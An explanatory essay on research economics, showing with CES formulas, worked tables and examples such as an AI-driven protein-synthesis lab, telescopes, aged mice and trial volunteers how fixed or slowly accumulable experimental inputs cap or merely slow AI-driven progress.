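# Fixed and accumulable inputs in research: when scarce experiments cap AI-driven progress and when they only slow it

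## How research combines thinking with experiments

Economists who study growth model research much as they model a factory, with resources going in each year and discoveries, designs and methods coming out. One input is cognitive labour, the thinking that people or AI systems do to choose a question, design a test and make sense of the result. The others are complementary inputs, such as microscopes, reagents, computing time, and the hours or years that a process takes to run. Research needs these alongside thinking, which can replace them only poorly. Some complementary inputs are accumulable, meaning that investment can increase their supply. Others stay fixed however much anyone spends, at least with current technology.

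The mix of thinking and experiments varies a lot between fields. Wages make up about two thirds of research and development spending in the American and OECD figures that the economist Benjamin Jones uses in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), and machines, materials and buildings make up the rest. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is cognitive. To develop a cancer drug, researchers work out the structure of a protein with electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, look for a compound that disrupts it, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people.

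### One experiment, taken apart

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe an experiment that almost completely separates the two kinds of input. The team, from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI, which develops the GPT-5 language model, wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a tube using the contents of broken-open cells (the lysate) instead of living ones. Each reaction mixes lysate, a DNA template, amino acids, salts, energy sources and other ingredients, which interact in ways that make the best recipe hard to predict.

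GPT-5 did most of the thinking. It proposed a batch of recipes, received the measured yields, wrote notes on what might explain them, and proposed the next batch. Ginkgo's automated laboratory did the physical part. Machines dispensed reactions of 20 microlitres into plastic plates with 384 wells, incubators kept the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and an optical reader measured how much of a fluorescent protein each well had made. People prepared the lysate and reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the robots' protocols. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, with 480 of those plates used in six rounds of design and testing. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best recipe in the earlier literature.

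Thinking replaced plates to some degree. Before the team showed GPT-5 the leading paper on the subject, the model had already suggested several of the ingredients behind that paper's savings. Language models were less successful at judging a whole recipe in advance. In the first three rounds, a second model, told to act as a principal investigator, scored the designs, and the best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Costs also kept falling in later rounds that used no scoring. Smith and colleagues do not treat this as conclusive, but it fits what bench scientists would expect, that someone has to run the reaction to find out how well a recipe works.

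The materials mattered too. Cost and yield both improved sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the rival paper. But the staff had just improved the lysate and the DNA template, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from each change. Once design and pipetting were no longer scarce, reagents became the scarce input. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, an autonomous laboratory runs thousands of reactions in the time a human team might need for dozens, and at that scale the cost of reagents becomes the limit.

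### How easily one input replaces another

Economists use elasticities to measure how much a shortage of experiments matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution, σ, applies the same idea to the mix of two inputs. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will use more thinking per experiment, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Halving the relative price of thinking quadruples the ratio if σ = 2. If σ = 0.5, the ratio rises to only about 1.4 times its old value, because extra ideas are worth little without the means to test them.

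The usual formula with this property is the constant-elasticity function, so named because σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

R = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here R is research effort, the combined flow of all research inputs per year. C is cognitive labour, X is the complementary input, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of cognitive labour. Measuring C and X in units of their present amounts makes C, X and R all equal 1 today.

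When σ is close to zero, R is the smaller of C and X, and a surplus of either adds nothing. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, C^a·X^(1−a), in which each extra percent of thinking raises R by the same percentage, however much thinking there already is. When σ is above 1, the plentiful input can sustain research on its own. The case of interest is σ below 1, where the inputs are complements. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe this as a "weak link" function, "bounded by its scarcest argument".

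Take a = 1/2 and σ = 0.5. Then ρ = (0.5 − 1)/0.5 = −1, and the formula reduces to the harmonic mean of the two inputs:

R = 2CX/(C + X)

With C = X = 1, this gives R = 1. If AI multiplies cognitive labour by a thousand while X stays the same, R becomes 2 × 1,000 × 1 / 1,001, or about 1.998, so research effort slightly less than doubles. The table compares this with the results for higher values of σ, with X = 1 throughout.

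| Cognitive labour C | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 31.6 | 266 |

Most of the gain in the σ = 0.5 column comes early. At the start, 1% more thinking raises R by half a percent. By the bottom row, it raises R by only about a thousandth of a percent, while 1% more experiments raises R by almost a full percent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", which in this example fall almost to zero.

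It is uncertain how low σ is in real research. Jones models research as many tasks, with a bottleneck parameter that plays the role of ρ. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated this parameter separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field and near −1 in the median field, which corresponds to the σ = 0.5 of the worked case. However, the study varied the people on a team, not their machines, so it is only indirect evidence of how well thinking can substitute for equipment.

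Jones also offers a cruder test: look at what happened when an important research task became much faster. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not advanced correspondingly faster. He makes the same point about AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which on its own speeds up drug design as a whole only a little. These examples suggest a bottleneck, but a field can also slow down for other reasons, and the test cannot distinguish a bottleneck from a growing scarcity of good ideas.

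For AI research, estimates of σ point in opposite directions. The input that complements thinking is computing power, which researchers need to run experiments on new models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data on AI companies and estimate σ at 2.58 when X is all the computing power used for research, but at −0.10 when X is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. The function does not allow a negative σ, but the margin of error includes zero, so the second estimate can be read as zero, meaning that thinking cannot replace such experiments at all. Much of the disagreement over σ is therefore about how to define X.

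Other writers assume a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the Cobb–Douglas form with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour, based on labour's share of American research spending. Under these assumptions, a thousandfold rise in thinking raises research effort about 126-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks of AI research are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, which would give an answer much closer to the first column of the table.

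Past data may never settle the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that the usual estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. In the second row of the table, where C has doubled, the three columns run from 1.33 to 1.46, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. In the last row they run from 1.998 to 266. Applying a historical σ to a world of abundant AI labour therefore means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

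### From research effort to technology

Research effort matters for what it adds to the technology level A, the stock of usable knowledge. In models of AI research A usually means the quality of AI software. The standard link between them is the idea equation:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is how much technology improves per year. The constant δ converts units. The exponent λ determines how much improvement increases when more effort is applied at the same time. If λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the improvement. Economists usually expect less, because teams duplicate one another's work and some problems are hard to split among many people. If λ = 0.5, twice the effort brings 1.41 times the improvement.

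The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect current research. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If β is zero, constant effort sustains constant growth. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, for example, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same effort. A negative β would mean that discoveries make further discoveries easier. Historical evidence favours a positive β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress.

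Chan and colleagues use the same equation for AI software, but they set aside limits on computing power and data, so R is research labour alone. Averaging earlier estimates from three areas of AI research, they get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 is odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. One likely reason for the high λ is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers over the years the estimates cover. Chan and colleagues warn that the figures may credit researchers with gains that the extra computers made possible, which is a reason to treat both numbers with a lot of caution.

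Together, the two equations show how a scarce input limits growth. Suppose λ = β = 1, σ is still 0.5, and cognitive labour rises a thousandfold while X stays at 1. R almost doubles, and so does the growth rate of technology. But ideas get harder to find as A rises, so once A has doubled, growth is back to about the rate it had before the AI researchers arrived.

### Whether the scarce input can grow

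Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems take over AI research, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again, until years of progress happen in months. They also name frictions that could prevent it, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and processes that take time.

The hypothesis concerns thinking, C, but at σ = 0.5 a forecast depends far more on experiments, X. Once C is very large, R is close to 2X and changes only when X does. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything so far, including σ = 0.5 and a thousandfold rise in thinking. One believes that the supply of experiments cannot grow, and expects R to stop just short of 2. The other expects investment to raise the supply tenfold, which gives R = 19.8, and eventually a thousandfold, which gives R = 1,000. For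 the second forecaster, low substitutability delays progress for as long as it takes to build laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues include such a route in their models of AI progress, where higher economic output pays for more computing power and data and so may loosen the bottleneck.

The distinction also limits what can be carried over from older growth models. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the scarce input is human researchers, whose number saving cannot increase, while machines accumulate as the economy grows. If abundant AI labour reverses those roles, making thinking plentiful and equipment scarce, then money can buy more of the scarce input, and scarcity need not hold back growth. It still does where the scarce input is something money cannot buy, such as time. Ginkgo could run more plates by installing more incubators, but each plate would still need its 20 hours of incubation.

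## What makes an input accumulable, slow or fixed

Growth theory calls inputs like Ginkgo's incubators reproducible. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, uses the term for factors of production that people can accumulate over time, such as machines and skills. Non-reproducible factors, such as land, are available in the same quantity in every period, so a country that saves more ends up with more machines but no more land.

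This division leaves out how long the accumulating takes. A laboratory that needs six years of construction is reproducible, but for a forecast of the next two years it might as well be land. Three classes are therefore more useful than two:

- An accumulable input is one whose quantity people can raise by spending output on making more of it.
- A slow input is an accumulable input that nobody can expand within the period in question, because building or producing it takes too long.
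- A fixed input is one whose quantity, rate or duration no amount of investment changes with the technology in hand.

For the quantity of an input, X, one equation covers all three:

dX/dt = I(t−τ)/p − d·X(t)

Here I is annual spending on making more of the input, p is the price of a unit, d is the share that wears out each year, and τ is the delay between paying for a unit and using it. If p is finite and τ is short compared with the forecast period, the input is accumulable. If p is finite but τ is longer than the period, the input is slow, because units ordered during the period arrive after it ends. If people can't buy another unit at any price, the first term is zero whatever they spend, and the input is fixed. The class depends on the period and the technology as well as on the input, so a claim that experiments are fixed is incomplete without a date.

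### Scarce, essential and binding

An input is scarce if it is expensive now or if people have to queue for it. Prices can fall and queues can shorten, so scarcity today is weak evidence about supply in ten years. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper about which jobs machines will take over, distinguishes physical tasks that would take a huge but finite amount of computing power to automate from those that no amount could automate. People may keep doing the first kind while computing power is limited, but they will keep doing the second kind, if it is essential, however much computing power there is.

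An input is essential if output is zero without it. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, argue that all production needs both physical action and instructions for that action, and that neither yields anything alone. An essential input puts a ceiling on research only when σ is below 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), research effort is zero without experiments, but extra thinking keeps raising research effort even if the number of experiments stays the same.

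An input binds when it limits output at present, so that more of it would help a lot and more of anything else would help little. In the σ = 0.5 example, experiments come to bind only because thinking has grown. An input can therefore be fixed for centuries without binding. Land is the usual example. According to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, people have built on only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. An input can also bind without being fixed, as at Ginkgo, where the cost of reagents became the limit although anyone with money can order more.

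An input's share of income is one sign of whether it limits growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that if a fixed factor complements machinery, its share rises towards one as machinery accumulates. The share of natural resources is below 5% today and not noticeably rising, so they do not expect a hard resource limit soon.

The word "bottleneck" needs care for a similar reason. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* takes its definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo, who calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. With σ = 0.5, experiments meet this definition because research effort has a ceiling unless their number grows. With σ = 2, they don't cap research effort, but they still meet the definition because the gain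 per extra unit of experiments keeps rising as thinking grows. It goes from 0.5 to about 8.2 when thinking rises a thousandfold. A bottleneck in this sense may therefore be an input that is only becoming more valuable, and the definition doesn't specify whether anyone can make more of it.

### Fixed in quantity, in rate or in duration

Some inputs, such as people with a rare disease or good sites for an observatory, are fixed in quantity, though the stock can still shrink. Several of the most important ground-based telescopes stand in Chile's Atacama Desert because its skies are among the darkest and clearest in the world. Scientific American's *Astronomers declare rare dark-sky victory over scrapped energy project in Chile* describes an energy company's plan for a complex that could have come within five kilometres of one of them, the Paranal Observatory. ESO (2026), the European organisation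 that runs Paranal, confirmed in February that the company had formally withdrawn the plan. Studies mentioned in Astronomy's *Energy company cancels controversial project near world’s darkest skies* (2026) suggest that the night sky brightens by about 10% a year, which would double its brightness in a little over seven years.

Other inputs are fixed in rate. A cell line that doubles once a day takes ten days to grow from a million cells to a billion, since ten doublings multiply the number by about a thousand. Money cannot make the cells divide faster, but a laboratory that already has a thousand flasks of a million cells each has its billion at once. Extra flasks don't help if all the cells must descend from a single edited cell, because the laboratory must then wait for about thirty doublings.

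A five-year follow-up, in which doctors check how many patients are alive five years after treatment, has a fixed duration. Enrolling ten times as many patients would make the result about three times as precise, but it would still take five years. Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments on people often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades.

Suppose a laboratory has n units of an input at work. If the input is fixed in quantity, n cannot exceed some number N. If it is fixed in rate, the units together do n·r of work a year, where n can grow but no one can change r. If it is fixed in duration, all n results arrive after a time T. Starting ten times as many follow-ups each year eventually brings ten times as many results each year, but the first results arrive no sooner.

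### Four tests

Four questions, taken in order, are usually enough to classify an input:

1. Spending: can people spend output to make more of it?
2. Time: how long does that take, compared with the period of the forecast?
3. Copies: can extra units run side by side to the same effect?
4. Ingredients: does anything essential to making it fail the spending test?

The spending test matches Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of an accumulable input. They give empty space as an example of an input that fails it. If space became valuable, people could invest as much as they liked in reaching it, but the speed of light would still limit how fast their access grew.

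The time test separates slow inputs from accumulable ones. Erdil and Besiroglu allow that even ordinary capital may have "intrinsic timescales" that limit how fast people can add to it, and they treat this as a quantitative question of how the delay compares with the growth of the economy. A factory can therefore count as accumulable in a forecast for 2040 but slow in a forecast for next year.

Having more of an input that passes both tests may still not produce more research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. Someone who doubles all the inputs to bread can at least bake the same loaves twice. Doubling the inputs to research could also produce the same work twice, but the second copy of a discovery is nearly worthless. Extra units pass the copies test only if there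 is different work for them to do and none of them has to wait for another's result. A second microscope passes if there are other samples to look at, but a second team cannot help with an experiment whose design depends on last month's outcome.

The ingredients test identifies inputs that look accumulable at first but later stop being so. Governments can pay for more telescopes like Europe's Extremely Large Telescope, now under construction on a mountaintop in the Atacama, and two telescopes can watch different parts of the sky. But each one needs a dark, dry site, and such sites are limited. Similarly, in Rebelo's model, growth can continue forever if people can make a core of capital goods without using any non-reproducible factor, directly or indirectly.

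### Telescopes, accelerators, mice and volunteers

The table applies the tests over two periods. The entries are judgements, and the last column gives the developments most likely to overturn them.

| Input | Over one year | Over fifteen years | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a space telescope | Slow | Accumulable | Cheaper launches and standard designs |
| Particle accelerator | Slow | Accumulable, at great cost | Smaller machines that reach the same energy |
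| Two-year-old mice | Slow | Accumulable in number, fixed in duration | Cell tests that can stand in for old animals |
| Volunteers with a common disease | Accumulable | Accumulable, up to the number of patients | Trials that need fewer people |
| Volunteers with a rare disease | Fixed | Fixed | Trials that need fewer people |
| Regulatory approval | Fixed by rule | Open to political change | A new rule |
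| Expert technicians | Slow | Accumulable, up to the number of able people | Robots that can do the work |

Telescope time is scarce. The Space Telescope Science Institute's (STScI) *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (2026) records that astronomers asked for 99,782 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope and received 8,009. For the next round, the Canadian Astronomical Society's *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals* (2026) gives a supply of up to 7,700 hours. Requests came to 138,460 hours, or 18 for every hour on offer, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. A year has only 8,760 hours, so 7,700 is already 88% of the most one telescope could supply, and more good proposals would only lengthen the queue. Any large increase in hours has to come from another telescope, which nobody can build within a year. But a space telescope does not need a dark site on the ground, which is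 what limits observatories in the Atacama.

For a particle accelerator, the copies test matters most. Amodei writes that physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and that much greater intelligence might help mainly by speeding up the construction of a bigger machine. A second accelerator of the same size would double the number of collisions without raising their energy. That would help physicists study rare events, but not find particles too heavy for either machine to produce. More accelerators of the same size are therefore an accumulable input for some questions in physics but don't help with others.

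The supply of aged mice is slow to grow, and the time each mouse takes to age is fixed. A biologist who wants two-year-old mice next month can only buy those that someone bred two years ago, whatever she is willing to pay. Over five years a breeder can supply as many as customers order, given cages and feed, but each mouse still takes two years to reach that age. A laboratory that knows its questions well in advance can avoid the wait by keeping mice of every age in stock, but not when the experiment depends on a new discovery, such as a drug that the mice must take from birth. Amodei suggests that AI might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, which would remove the wait by replacing the mice.

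Whether the supply of human volunteers is accumulable depends on the disease. Millions of people have high blood pressure, so a company that pays for more clinics and advertising can usually enrol more of them. The supply looks accumulable until trials begin to run out of patients, which happens early for a rare disease. Suppose 2,000 people worldwide have a condition and each trial needs 200 of them. At most ten trials can run at once, even if every patient takes part and AI has designed a thousand promising drugs. Spending more cannot increase the number of patients, though better trial designs could allow more trials with the same 2,000.

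### Limits set by rules

A company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, so approval is an input to medical progress, much as volunteers are. Part of it is accumulable, since a government can hire more reviewers when applications pile up, and AI might do some of the reading. But a company cannot pay to skip a trial that the law requires. That requirement is fixed for the company, though the legislature that wrote it could change it by a vote, without the expense or delay of building anything.

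Approval is one kind of institutional limit, in which a law, rule or custom sets the quantity, rate or duration of an input. Ethics review is another, and so is any requirement that a person supervise a machine. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how laws against using AI in hospitals or courtrooms without adequate human supervision would create an artificial bottleneck, because people would still be required after machines could do the whole job. Economic models can treat such a limit as a fixed input, but how long it lasts depends on politics.

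There is evidence that such limits erode when a technology is valuable. Erdil and Besiroglu note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers, and by the 1840s the government had given up and repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules on AI to work about as imperfectly as nuclear arms control, and think regulation is unlikely to prevent a large acceleration of growth. Amodei, by contrast, lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked but had much less effect than they could have had, because of regulation or misplaced fears.

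The English precedent seems weaker for approvals than for machines. A smuggled loom works as well as a legal one, but an unapproved drug cannot reach most of its patients through ordinary hospitals and insurers. Pressure on approval rules therefore has to work through the people who make them. Amodei thinks AI could help by improving the trial system, or by helping to create jurisdictions where trials are less bureaucratic. Either change would remove paperwork but would not shorten the biological waiting times.

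### Why human labour was the input that could not accumulate

Expert technicians take years to train, so over one year they are a slow input. Over fifteen years, whether they are fixed or accumulable depends on whether enough people can learn the skill. Trammell and Korinek show that if too few can, a model can treat skilled workers exactly as it treats land, with a fixed supply and wages that rise as machines accumulate. If the skill is widely teachable, technicians are accumulable, because investment in training colleges increases their supply.

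Economists have long applied similar reasoning to the whole workforce. A firm can hire workers away from other firms, but an economy cannot add people just because output rises. Population growth depends on parents' decisions, and rich countries do not have more children in proportion to what they invest. As Trammell and Korinek put it, capital accumulates with output whereas labour does not. Machines and workers are complements, so each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, and saving alone cannot keep income per person growing. Rich economies have instead relied on technology that makes each worker more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

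In earlier centuries, labour grew with output. The available technology limited how many people a region could feed, so higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu count the accelerating growth of those centuries as evidence for models in which labour responds to output. The link between output and population ended around 1900, when birth rates stopped rising with income.

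Training lets each worker's skill grow even if the number of workers does not. Rebelo counts skills as a reproducible factor that can accumulate without end. Growiec and colleagues instead assume an upper limit on an individual's skill, since people cannot rewire their brains, schooling has diminishing returns, and everyone eventually dies.

If machines can do the work, labour follows the same equation as incubators. Erdil and Besiroglu write it as

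dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δ·L

where L is the number of workers, human or digital, Y is output, s is the share of output that people invest, f is the share of investment that goes into AI workers, c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and δ is the share that wears out each year. They estimate c at about $15,000, assuming that AI software becomes as efficient as the human brain and that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that price, a trillion dollars buys the equivalent of 67 million workers. Their model then gives growth above 30% a year if people invest at least a fifth of output, even with no improvement in technology.

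The estimate depends heavily on the brain's assumed computing speed. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which researchers also consider plausible, each digital worker costs ten times as much, and Erdil and Besiroglu say that such growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. The $15,000 also excludes robot bodies, so it fits a researcher's thinking better than a technician's manual work. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software matched the brain.

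Growiec and colleagues observe that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the number of digital workers grows until they fill the available computers. After that, the supply of AI labour can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless each copy needs less computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares such efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour. With a fixed stock of computers and no efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers is also fixed, however capable each becomes. AI labour is therefore accumulable over years, as companies add computers, but over a few months it can grow only through better software.

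Some human inputs do not become accumulable even when machines can do human work. A robot could replace the technician who draws blood in a drug trial, but the trial would still need patients.

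## What a fixed input caps

Suppose AI keeps adding cognitive labour while the number of experiments stays at X. When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ in the research function is negative, so the thinking term, a·C^ρ, shrinks as C grows. At σ = 0.5, for instance, ρ is −1 and C^ρ is 1/C, which falls to a thousandth once thinking has risen a thousandfold. In the limit the thinking term vanishes and only the experiments are left:

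R → (1−a)^(1/ρ)·X = (1−a)^(σ/(σ−1))·X

This limit is the ceiling, the most research effort that unlimited thinking can produce with the present supply of experiments. It is proportional to X and otherwise depends only on σ and a.

### How far away the ceiling is

The table gives the ceiling for a = 1/2 and X = 1, along with research effort after thinking has risen a thousandfold and a millionfold.

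| σ | Ceiling | R when C = 1,000 | R when C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.998 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 5.04 | 4.48 | 5.01 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 16.6 | 88.4 |

At σ = 0.2, unlimited thinking adds only 19% to research effort. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times today's effort, and reaching even half of it would take about seven billion times as much thinking. A forecaster who believes σ = 0.9 can therefore ignore the ceiling over any period of practical interest. Thinking still has diminishing returns, though. A thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 16.6, about half the 31.6 given by the Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling.

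The ceiling also depends on the weight a, which equals the share of today's research budget that goes to thinking if a laboratory spends its money well. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/(1−a), which is 3 in a field that spends two thirds of its budget on thinking and about 1.1 in a field that spends a tenth. Benjamin Jones points out that computer engineers know this case as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

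Economists have better evidence that σ is below 1 than for any particular value. Part of that evidence comes from what firms pay for computers. When σ is below 1 and an input becomes more abundant, its price falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises, so it earns a smaller share of income. Charles Jones (not Benjamin) and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that computers earned about 4.3% of American business income around 2000 and earn about 3.0% now, although computing power has grown enormously. The share rose during the late 1990s, so the pattern is not perfectly regular, and it concerns the whole economy rather than research.

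For the value of σ, Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. With a = 1/2, those values give ceilings between 1.35 and 5. Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper bounds on how well one task replaces another, because firms also respond to prices by shifting tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks are. For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a wider range of σ, from 0 to 0.83, which with a = 1/2 would put the ceiling anywhere from 1 to about 30. Knowing only that thinking and experiments are complements therefore leaves open whether the ceiling is a few percent above today's research effort or thirty times that level.

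### Effort, growth and level

People who say that a fixed input caps progress may mean that it caps research effort per year, the growth rate of technology, or the level technology can ever reach. The formula above gives a cap only on research effort.

The growth rate of technology, A, is δ·R^λ·A^(−β), so a ceiling on research effort, R, caps growth only if β is zero or positive. If β is positive, growth can never be faster than it would be with today's technology and R at its ceiling, because A only rises and a higher A slows growth. If β is zero, the growth rate can stay at that maximum forever. If β is negative, discoveries make further discoveries easier, and the growth rate has no cap even though research effort does. For example, with β = −1, λ = 1, δ = 0.02 and R held at 2, the idea equation becomes dA/dt = 0.04·A², and technology starting at A = 1 reaches infinity after 25 years.

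Few economists would take that last case literally. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, allow that a negative β might at most describe a passing phase of growth. With the positive β that historical evidence favours, a cap on research effort does imply a cap on the growth rate. But this argument depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as on how poorly thinking replaces experiments, and someone could accept the claim about experiments while rejecting the one about ideas.

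Neither equation caps the level of technology. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a short proof. Suppose technology levelled off at some maximum. Research effort would still be positive, and under the idea equation, positive effort at any finite level of technology produces further improvement, so technology would rise past that maximum. The proof works however small R is, as long as it does not fall towards zero.

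A true maximum has to come from somewhere else, such as physics. Aghion and colleagues mention Carnot's theorem, which limits the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. No number of experiments will let a power station exceed that limit. Here the best possible result is fixed, and more experiments would only help engineers reach it sooner.

### A speed-up that fades

With research effort constant, the idea equation has an exact solution. Multiplying both sides of dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β) by β·A^(β−1) turns the left side into the yearly change in A^β, and on the right side A cancels out:

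d(A^β)/dt = β·δ·R^λ

So A^β rises by the same amount every year. Starting from a level A0, technology after t years is

A(t) = (A0^β + β·δ·R^λ·t)^(1/β)

Technology grows without bound for any positive β, but its growth rate, δ·R^λ/(A0^β + β·δ·R^λ·t), falls towards zero. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, if the first doubling takes 25 years, the next two take 50 and 100.

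The table compares three levels of research effort. It assumes λ = β = 1, A0 = 1 and δ = 0.02, so today's effort initially produces 2% growth. Each cell gives the level of technology, then its growth rate in that year.

| Year | R = 1 (today's effort) | R = 2 (ceiling at σ = 0.5) | R = 5 (about the ceiling at σ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, growing 2% | 1, growing 4% | 1, growing 10% |
| 25 | 1.5, growing 1.3% | 2, growing 2% | 3.5, growing 2.9% |
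| 50 | 2, growing 1% | 3, growing 1.3% | 6, growing 1.7% |
| 100 | 3, growing 0.67% | 5, growing 0.8% | 11, growing 0.91% |
| 500 | 11, growing 0.18% | 21, growing 0.19% | 51, growing 0.20% |

At the start, the economy with R = 5 grows five times as fast as the one with R = 1. After 500 years their growth rates are nearly identical, because the growth rate approaches 1/(β·t) whatever the value of R. Technology remains more advanced than in the R = 1 economy, by a factor that approaches R^(λ/β). A one-time rise in research effort therefore speeds up progress only for a while, but it permanently raises the level of technology.

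The comparison with R = 1 somewhat overstates AI's effect, because it assumes that cognitive labour would never have grown without AI. Suppose instead that it would have grown by 4% a year anyway, through more and better-trained researchers. With X fixed and σ = 0.5, research effort would have risen gradually towards the same ceiling of 2. The shortfall from that ceiling, added up over all future years, is about 35 years of research at today's rate. Research at the ceiling does two years' worth of today's work every year, so making up the shortfall takes about 17 years. The fixed input would eventually have limited human researchers too, so in this example the entire lasting effect of sudden, unlimited AI thinking is to put technology about 17 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

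Groth and colleagues object to treating falling growth as stagnation. They use the term "regular growth" for any path whose growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself, as in the solution above. They call β the damping coefficient. When β is zero, growth is exponential; when it is 1, technology gains the same amount every year; technology stands still only as β goes to infinity. They fitted the formula to income per person in rich countries after the Second World War and found damping coefficients from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. The fit was close, but they do not claim that it is better than the more common view that these countries were settling into steady exponential growth. Germany was also rebuilding after the war, so its slowdown is weak evidence about research.

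Their paper also contains a reason to doubt that technology would keep rising. The solution above holds R at its ceiling forever, so someone has to keep paying for research that yields a smaller percentage gain each year. Groth and colleagues studied a planner who divides a constant population between research and manufacturing. If the planner values the future even slightly less than the present, everybody eventually moves into manufacturing, and both technology and consumption stop rising. If the planner values all generations equally, research can go on, and growth can take any form between exponential and stagnant, depending on the other parameters. Cheap AI thinking would presumably weaken the incentive to stop, since research would no longer take people away from manufacturing, but experiments would still cost money.

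### Essential tasks that are hard to improve

So far, R has stayed at a fixed ceiling. In the most dramatic forecasts for AI, research effort rises with technology. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe how that could happen. If machines can do every research task, better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Under fairly general conditions, this loop produces what they call a Type II growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. In a milder Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date.

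If research depends on an essential input that cannot grow, adding machines does not keep increasing research. Aghion and colleagues show this for a fixed number of human researchers. They model research as many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, with σ between tasks below 1. If AI takes over an additional share of the tasks only once, machines keep accumulating, but research effort ends up proportional to the number of researchers. The speed-up fades, as in the last section, and growth rises permanently only if β is zero.

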